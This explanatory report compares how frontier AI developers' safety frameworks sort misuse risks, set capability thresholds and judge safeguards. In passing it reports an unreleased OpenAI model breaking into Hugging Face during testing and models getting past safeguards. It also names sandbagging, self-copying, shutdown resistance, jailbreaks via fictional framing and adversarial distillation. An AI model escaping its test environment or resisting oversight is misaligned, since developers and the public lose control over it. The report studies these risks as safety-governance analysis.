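# How AI Developers Decide Which Risks They Can Manage Alone and Which Need Outside Coordination

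## Misuse risks, safety frameworks and three kinds of response

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their models write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and people can use each of these abilities to cause harm. The harms range from a forged invoice to an epidemic. The companies handle some of them through ordinary rules for users. For others, they test each new model and hold it back until special protections are in place. Anthropic and OpenAI now also argue that no single company can contain certain risks, because the danger to the public depends on what every developer does.

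### Basic terms

**Misuse** occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by having a chatbot write fraudulent emails that appear to come from a bank. **Loss of control** occurs when an AI system causes harm by acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes the breach as one of several incidents in which models got past their safeguards during testing. The same ability can create both risks, since a model that is good at breaking into computers is useful to criminals and harder to keep inside a test environment. However, rules for users don't restrain a model that acts on its own.

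A model's **weights** are the numbers set during training, stored as a set of files. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the filters and account checks on the company's servers, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Theft of the weights therefore undoes most other protections. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and these models are called open-weight.

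A **jailbreak** is a way of wording a request so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. To guard against jailbreaks, developers use **classifiers**, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block material on a forbidden subject. The fictional framing may get past the model's training, but a classifier that checks only for instructions on growing a dangerous pathogen can still block the reply. Classifiers also fail, so Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks that defeat them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* counts hundreds of participants in this program. In October 2026, the company reported that its own automated system had met the goal of matching their combined results.

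A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A **capability threshold** is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards under the framework. OpenAI, for example, sets one at the point where a model gives real help to a novice (someone with only basic technical training) who is trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon. This threshold is based on **uplift**, the improvement a model makes in a person's chance of completing a harmful task. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were whatever is on the market today, each new model would look like a small step beyond the last, and none might ever reach the threshold.

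### Where the frameworks came from

The nonprofit evaluator METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic put the first one into effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write such policies, and four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve include safeguards for released models and eleven include security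 for model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds. The total may have grown since, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

Developers revise these texts over time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the latest known is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still cited the old text in September and appears not to have published a replacement.

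### Three kinds of response

Together, the companies' documents show three ways of dealing with a risk: usage rules, thresholds with special safeguards, and appeals for action beyond the company. This division is a reconstruction, as no developer appears to have published it in this form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest. Anthropic says in the introduction that its Usage Policy and its research on societal effects deal with concerns other than catastrophic risk. For each severe risk, a table lists the company's own plan beside its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

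Fraud is a typical risk that developers manage through usage rules. A person who uses a model to write phishing emails breaks the company's terms, and the company can refuse the request or close the account. Much of this enforcement happens after release, and developers accept that some fraud will get through. They do not normally withhold a model for being able to write persuasive emails, presumably because each fraud does limited damage and banks and the police also help prevent it.

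Severe misuse is treated differently, mainly in what the developer has to show. Anthropic's first threshold covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. For these models, the company runs classifiers, exempts trusted users whose work requires it, keeps looking for new jailbreaks and protects the weights. It still bans users who break its usage policy, but bans alone are no longer enough. Anthropic thinks a developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which includes showing that its protections are hard to bypass reliably.

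OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High must have safeguards ready before release, and a model at Critical must have them in place while it is still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, reports that Astra is the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity: given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has also used restricted access, which means releasing a capability only to approved users. In November it gave a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

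Developers call for outside action because one company's safeguards protect only against that company's models. Anthropic argues that if it stopped to build protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough. In November, chief executive Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation that would include audits and limits on the speed of development.

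OpenAI made a similar appeal around the beginning of December 2026, when it called on the leading developers to adopt common safety standards, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI already applies a threshold method of this form to itself, but the common standards would apply to everyone, so a company would not lose business by being cautious.

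The kind of response a risk receives can change, and political manipulation is the clearest example. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, with a top threshold for content strong enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. The company dropped the category in April 2025, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that it no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion to usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and to investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, agreed that persuasion calls partly for a response from society at large but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

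OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to show how the company meets Californian and European law, brought the category back by naming harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. But OpenAI's treatment of the risk has hardly changed. The company calls its approach exploratory, gives no graded tiers of the kind it has for biology and cyberattack, and thinks monitoring after release will probably work better than testing before it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation in its own framework beside weapons and cyberattack. Listing a risk as severe is therefore weak evidence of how a company will handle it.

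### One risk, two responses

A developer can use more than one of the three responses for the same risk. For new kinds of biological weapon, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider set of uses, which it can do alone. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and give these to policymakers. The second plan makes sense only if the company expects that defenses beyond its classifiers will be needed, or that somebody else's model will lack such classifiers.

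A more recent case is the use of AI to speed up AI research, which bears more on loss of control than on misuse. Anthropic's threshold is met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared the threshold met, based on expectation, in an amended stock-market filing of 10 November 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same post he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

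So Anthropic adopts the short wait by itself and argues for one at least four times as long. Amodei defends the 14 days on the grounds that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and he left room to lengthen it. Competition may explain the gap, an inference that is easy to draw from Anthropic's own account of what happens to a developer that pauses alone. If it is right, a company sorts measures as well as risks, adopting the part it can sustain while rivals do nothing and recommending the rest to everyone.

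### How severe a harm must be

The companies define "severe" very differently. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 gives no figure. It refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. The closest it comes to a measure is a footnote on new chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

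OpenAI's two thresholds for financial damage differ by a factor of two hundred or more. A cyberattack that cost businesses $5 billion would count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall far short under the *Preparedness Framework*. Under Anthropic's wording, it would be debatable whether the attack was globally destabilizing. It is a little odd that OpenAI set the lower threshold in the document it wrote to satisfy the law and the higher one in its voluntary document, which it describes as the foundation of its approach and as going beyond legal requirements. The thresholds probably differ because the documents serve different purposes. Legislators wanted to cover any large disaster, while OpenAI wanted to concentrate its heaviest precautions on a few risks, which it selects by five criteria.

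Cutting the death toll from thousands to fifty did not change OpenAI's capability thresholds for biological weapons, which are almost word for word the same in both documents. The lower threshold is help for novices with known threats, and the higher is new threats or fully automated production. The lists of risks differ more. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, while the later document adds manipulation and a broader category of loss of control, probably because it also serves as OpenAI's summary for the European Union's code of practice. A figure for deaths or dollars therefore does little by itself to determine which risks qualify. Someone still has to judge whether a given ability could plausibly lead to a harm of that size, and how directly.

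## The tests that put a risk on the severe list

OpenAI uses five published criteria to decide which capabilities to track. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five. OpenAI then tests its new frontier models for that capability and prepares safeguards in advance. A capability that doesn't meet all five but could still contribute to severe harm may become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting release thresholds.

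The criteria come from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which OpenAI appears not to have replaced. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI planned the rewrite after Astra approached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to set down its newer practices. The nine posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include system cards and a new Model Spec, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in September 2026 it judged Astra to be Critical under the old version.

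### The five criteria

To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that is:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
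4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators, using tools available in (for example) 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

An old kind of harm counts as "net new" if AI would let people cause it who couldn't before, or would make it far cheaper to cause. A test of a loosely related skill is not enough to make a risk "measurable." Whether a risk is measurable also depends partly on the testers, because a better experiment can make it measurable even if the danger hasn't changed.

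For each Tracked Category, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, approves a threat model that describes who might cause the harm and how. OpenAI then sets High and Critical thresholds and checks new models against them. For a Research Category, OpenAI develops threat models, works on better tests and publishes summaries of its findings where it can. The Safety Advisory Group reviews these findings from time to time, and OpenAI may move the category to the Tracked list, but it has set no deadline for doing so.

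One of the five Research Categories is nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern what a model might do by itself: carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, underperform on tests (sandbagging), copy itself and resist shutdown, or undermine its safeguards. Some of these affect releases indirectly, because once a model reaches High in a Tracked Category such as cybersecurity, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against the model itself causing harm. The report must show that those safeguards work despite any ability to undermine them that testers have found.

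### Four risks put to the test

OpenAI publishes the criteria and the resulting categories, but only some of the reasoning that connects them. The four cases below apply OpenAI's definitions as written, and each begins with the company's own reasons where it has given them.

#### A known biological weapon

The risk from known biological weapons meets all five criteria. The causal path is easy to describe: a person with basic training wants to make a recognized pathogen, lacks the practical skill and gets it from a model. OpenAI can test for this because it divides the work into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and has experts write evaluations that cover them. Some evaluations test laboratory troubleshooting, where a novice would be most likely to get stuck. OpenAI also tests whether a model can use relevant tools directly, such as to order ingredients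 online.

The risk of AI-assisted biological attacks counts as "net new" because AI could let novices do what previously took a trained specialist, so many more people could attempt an attack. This is true even though governments made biological weapons decades before chatbots existed. The harm is also hard to undo, because nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it is released.

Chemical weapons are in the same Tracked Category as biological weapons, but the evidence on chemical risk is somewhat less direct. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both.

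#### Online fraud

Fraud is plausible, and a researcher could measure how well a model writes a convincing fake message from a bank. Fraud might also count as net new, because a model that holds thousands of conversations at once could run a scam more cheaply than any criminal gang could have in 2021.

Fraud falls short on severity. A single fraud comes nowhere near causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. All the fraud in the world over several years might reach the financial figure, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not say whether separate crimes should be added together. The company's Frontier Governance Framework does address this in its lower threshold, which refers to a single incident. Fraud also fits the last criterion poorly, because banks can reverse some payments and companies can warn customers once they recognize a scam. Fraud therefore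 stays off the list because each loss is too small and may be repairable, even though AI may make the crime much more common.

#### Political persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to the framework's change log. It explained that the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which of the five criteria they fail.

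Severity is the test that persuasion most likely fails. For a persuasive chatbot to kill thousands of people, its arguments would have to work through the choices of voters, officials or soldiers, any of whom might decide differently. Those choices also make the risk hard to measure. An experimenter can find out whether a conversation changes somebody's opinion of a tax, but can't learn much from the result about the chance of mass violence. Persuasion is also usually slow enough for opponents to respond, although an election won by manipulation might be impossible to undo for years.

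OpenAI now relies on the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, as well as on its usage rules on campaigning and lobbying and its investigations of misuse. According to the framework, the Model Spec prohibits using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. The company says it also continues to study how persuasive its models are. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that develops ways to record where digital content came from, and has supported bills on the subject in Florida and California.

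OpenAI gives a familiar justification for this outside work: many of the problems of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". A company can therefore say it cannot solve a risk alone even when that risk falls below its threshold for severe harm, so the three kinds of response are not ordered by the severity of the risks.

OpenAI has changed the Model Spec since making it one of the main protections against manipulation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganized it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, and wants models to help users make their own decisions. The company acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text, so this protection is still partly a goal for training.

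One critic of the change, thezvi, asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess the company's argument. The response described it as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion as at least a Research Category. A chatbot's assessment of its developer's policy is weak evidence, but the suggestion is reasonable. It is hard to see how labels on digital content, or a better-informed public, would protect people from a model at OpenAI's old top threshold for persuasion. A company would want tests in place well before any model reached that level, even if none is known to be anywhere near it now, and the purpose of a Research Category is to support such early study.

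#### Nuclear weapons

OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological capabilities to a Research Category in 2025, mainly because the risk fell short on plausibility and measurability. It met the other tests, since a nuclear explosion would be severe and irremediable, and a terrorist group building a bomb with the help of AI would be net new.

Basic information about bomb design is public, but OpenAI points out that the expertise needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder also needs fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion), specialized equipment and a knowledge of ballistics. A model can explain the physics but can't supply the fissile material. These barriers make the causal path from a model's help to a weapon weaker than it is for a pathogen, which a person can grow from a small sample.

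Secrecy makes it hard to test whether a model can give real help with developing nuclear weapons. An evaluator has to know which answers are correct and which missing details would matter to a weapons program. In biology, a company can hire scientists who know this. For nuclear weapons, the people who know are generally barred by law from telling a company's testers, and a list of good test questions could itself reveal secrets. The developer therefore needs the government's knowledge to test its model. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If its research found that a model could meaningfully help, the company would strengthen safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors".

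OpenAI's models are still supposed to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and the company tests whether they do, but it has no threshold at which nuclear capability alone would delay a release. A year later, OpenAI included nuclear and radiological attacks among the systemic risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, but the two higher tiers in that category mention only biological and chemical threats. The framework repeats the explanation about classified knowledge almost word for word.

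### How Google DeepMind and Meta choose

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, researchers start with the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm in a high-risk domain, rather than with a checklist like OpenAI's. They then identify the minimum ability a model would need to contribute in those ways. The company calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level. For example, a small group might have money and a laboratory but lack the expertise to make a weapon. The level would be the point at which a model supplies enough of that expertise to add substantially to the expected harm.

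Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. The new level covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to evaluate this, and it promised further work on measurement.

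OpenAI and Google DeepMind were considering much the same danger from manipulation. Google DeepMind's method has no equivalent of OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, so harm that builds up over millions of conversations can qualify. Google DeepMind was also willing to set a threshold while it was still developing its tests. But the practical difference is smaller than it looks from their lists, because OpenAI still applies rules to manipulation and investigates it. Google DeepMind adds a point at which it must assess the danger of manipulation before releasing a model.

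OpenAI's criteria most closely resemble those in Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which OpenAI says in a footnote partly informed them. Meta considered outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI added "measurable" as a separate criterion, although Meta's definition of "plausible" similarly called for a threat scenario that testers could simulate.

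Meta's criteria are similar to OpenAI's, but Meta applied them differently. It started from specific catastrophic outcomes in two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. One of the cybersecurity outcomes is widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale frauds and scams, so Meta's severe list includes a version of a harm that seems to fail OpenAI's test. This is probably because Meta considered the combined damage from an automated campaign, whereas OpenAI has a high financial threshold and no stated rule for adding up losses. Whether a risk is listed as severe can therefore depend as much on how a company describes the harm as on the criteria it applies.

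Meta has since adopted a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it reported on loss of control as well as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

### The resulting lists

Anthropic publishes thresholds but no comparable set of selection criteria. The table in version 3.4 of its policy has four rows: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and automated research. It has no row for cyberattacks, the domain in which OpenAI's Astra reached Critical. Anthropic gives no specific reason in the table, and says only that the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. Part of the reason may be Anthropic's definition of catastrophe, which even a very costly cyberattack might not meet.

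A company can apply strong safeguards to a risk that has no threshold in its framework. Anthropic does this for cyberattack, which it controls with more than ordinary usage rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes automated blocks on cybersecurity work and three tiers of access for approved professionals.

The table below compares the lists. The Google DeepMind and Meta columns show dated versions, and "not listed" means only that the risk has no category or threshold of its own in that document.

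| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Listed | Two thresholds | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Listed with biological and chemical weapons | Not listed | Not listed |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Political persuasion or manipulation | Removed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
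| Large-scale fraud | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed under cyberattack |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Listed | Threshold | Not listed |
| Models acting against their developers' intentions | Research | Listed as exploratory | Threshold | Not listed |

Biological and chemical weapons are the only risk for which all four companies set thresholds. They also fit OpenAI's criteria most clearly, because an attack has a recognizable perpetrator, a sequence of steps that can be tested, and a sudden harm. The companies disagree most about risks that lack one of these features.

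### Does measurability exclude the wrong risks?

A risk must be measurable to become a Tracked Category, so a harm that nobody knows how to test for is excluded, however serious it might be. This seems to be a particular problem with harms that develop slowly or affect many people a little at a time. The requirement also gives a developer some control over its own obligations, because the developer decides how much to spend on designing tests.

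There is still a good argument for the requirement. A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Without a test, employees would have to argue about each release from intuition while under pressure to ship. A long list of vague dangers could also distract from the few that might kill thousands of people.

OpenAI addresses this drawback with its Research Category, which works as intended for nuclear weapons. The potential harm is enormous and the tests are inadequate, so the company keeps studying the risk without claiming to have a threshold. There is some evidence that such research can lead to graded tiers. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has them for autonomy and deception, which OpenAI treated as Research Categories a year earlier. However, OpenAI still calls most of these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

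The answer works less well for persuasion, which OpenAI left out of both groups. A Research Category doesn't have to meet the five criteria. It only needs the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. If poor measurement had been the only problem, OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category, as it did with nuclear weapons, but its stated reason for leaving persuasion out concerns severity. The objection is right that the method neglects diffuse harms, but it overstates the role of measurability. Even with better tests, a harm that is too gradual or too easily repaired would still fail the other criteria.

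OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement makes this harder to defend. Self-improvement is a Tracked Category, although OpenAI calls its possible consequences "hard-to-predict". The company can measure how much a model speeds up research, for example by asking whether it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. But the path from faster research to thousands of deaths is at least as indirect as the path from persuasion. OpenAI's main argument is that rapid progress could outrun its ability to find and control new dangers, including threats to its control of the AI system itself. That is a serious reason to track self-improvement, but tracking it on this basis shows that OpenAI sometimes accepts a good measure of a capability in place of a well-understood route to harm. The company describes its assessment as "holistic", which leaves room for such choices.

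Studying a risk also gives only limited protection against it. OpenAI made long, unsupervised action a Research Category in April 2025, and fifteen months later one of its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Promoting unsupervised action to a Tracked Category might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI was already tracking cyberattack risk. But the episode is a reason to doubt that tests for a poorly understood risk will be ready before it causes an incident.

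At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common standards and suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations, rather than on a list of harms. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. A general measure like perplexity could prompt caution before anyone had identified the particular danger, which is an advantage over the five criteria. However, it would not show whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen, so a developer would still need separate tests to decide which safeguards to build.

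## How a company judges that its own safeguards are enough

A developer can release a model that crosses a capability threshold only after adding safeguards and judging that they reduce the risk enough. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each make that judgment themselves. OpenAI has published a detailed procedure and reported on several of the steps as its model Astra went through them. It released Astra on 3 September 2026, less than four weeks after the first warning that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity.

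### From a crossed threshold to a release

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a score for each in advance that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and has the best tools available, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals and would use such tools too. The company treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people often find ways to get more out of a model later. Staff send the Safety Advisory Group the results in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

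On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. This mattered almost as much as finding that it was, because OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

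Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards to match. In practice the halt was partial. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models, which it attributed partly to the Hugging Face break-in. Smaller runs continued under tighter isolation and monitoring, while the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, four days before the formal finding.

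To choose safeguards, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a model could lead to severe harm and picks protections against each. It also decides how to measure every protection and how well it must perform. For misuse, the company has to support at least one of three claims about each route to harm:

- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
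- Usage monitoring: the company can stop people who do get help before they cause harm on an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who have the capability won't use it for severe harm.

Astra's safeguards drew on all three. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, made it more cautious with accounts it considered risky, ran classifiers, and investigated suspicious use. The company limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

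A Safeguards Report then sets out the routes to harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, any weaknesses in that evidence, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group considers this report along with the model's capabilities, the threat model, and the risk other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release.

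OpenAI's final standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it attaches no probability to that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that the company says almost nothing about how confident it must be in its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra announcement supports this criticism. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no score that Astra had needed to reach. Readers can tell that Astra is better protected than its predecessor, but not how OpenAI decided that the protection was enough.

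### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. "Leadership", OpenAI's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's advice, accept the remaining risk and release the model. It can also decide without hearing from the group, since OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any decision the members can't.

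Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive under this procedure. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, but it doesn't have to approve a release beforehand. If the committee learned of a bad decision a week after launch, it could withdraw the model but could not undo what people had already done with it.

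OpenAI has since added reviews at earlier points. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages (research, internal use and external release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. This corrects a real gap, because the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in were running in a research environment where OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all training and testing. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. The document is less clear about who decides whether a model can move to the next stage. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, with the board committee overseeing them.

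### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind asks its staff for a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. According to *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), staff develop the safeguards and the safety case together, and a corporate governance body reviews the result. The company makes the model generally available only if that body approves, and staff keep updating the case afterward. On paper, this is a stricter requirement than OpenAI's advisory recommendation, but its strength depends on who sits on the body, which the company did not say.

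Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, has a section on governance. A researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, analysed the framework in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and found that Google assigns responsibilities and provides for escalation, but does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

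The same version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in a note added to an earlier post. They sit below the Critical Capability Levels and concern "significant" rather than "severe" harm. A model that reaches one gets a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, so the formal process can begin before the model reaches the more dangerous level. There are two so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might be stealthy and aware enough of their situation to undermine human control. As the GovAI researcher points out, the weapons level is worded almost exactly like the critical one above it, and Google does not explain how much harm separates "significant" from "severe", so two evaluators who agree on what a model can do could still place it at different levels.

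Version 3.1 also strengthened the protection of model weights against theft. Google had been using a scale from the research organization RAND, whose *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand:

| RAND level | Attackers that the defenses should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
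| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

Google formerly recommended Level 2 for models with dangerous misuse capabilities. Its new "Security Level 2+" keeps that base and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and a team that responds to intrusions at any hour. Google appears to be addressing some of the attackers in Level 3 without claiming to meet that level in full, and the new level gives no assurance against a determined state.

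Anthropic set the pattern for some of these procedures, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own two reports parallel Anthropic's policy. In May 2025 Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to a model for the first time, Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

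ASL-3 had two parts. The deployment part protected the product with classifiers for weapons-related material, monitoring, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks and a process for fixing them quickly. The security part protected the weights with more than a hundred controls. One required a second person to authorize access. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, so that stealing such large files would take a long time and Anthropic would be more likely to notice. Anthropic did not claim that ASL-3 would stop states that specifically targeted the company, or the company's most sophisticated insiders.

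### Four conditions for containing a misuse risk

Each of these procedures ends in a judgment about one company's model. Whether that company can contain the risk is a broader question, because a person who wants dangerous help can ask through the company's product, get a copy of the model, or use a different model. Refusals, classifiers and account checks affect only the first route, so a company can contain a misuse risk alone only if four conditions hold. This report bases the conditions on its analysis of the companies' documents, and none of the companies publishes them as a test.

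1. **Attackers must go through the company's product.** OpenAI allows for the alternative in its testing rules: if it plans to publish a model's weights, its testers should try retraining the model, as an attacker could. Two of its three claims about misuse, monitoring and trusted access, also depend on knowing who the users are.
2. **The safeguards must hold against people who adapt.** An attacker whose first request fails will try another. OpenAI therefore proposes to measure how much effort testers need to break a protection, as well as how quickly staff repair a jailbreak once they know of it.
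3. **The weights and the capability must not leak.** Google DeepMind gives the reason, which is that anyone with the weights can remove most safeguards. A thief may not even need them. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI describes how people can train a second model on the first one's answers, so that it acquires similar abilities without the protections.
4. **No equally capable, unguarded model may be available.** OpenAI recognizes that another developer's release could raise the risk to the world and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". This is one reason the Safety Advisory Group must consider other companies' models.

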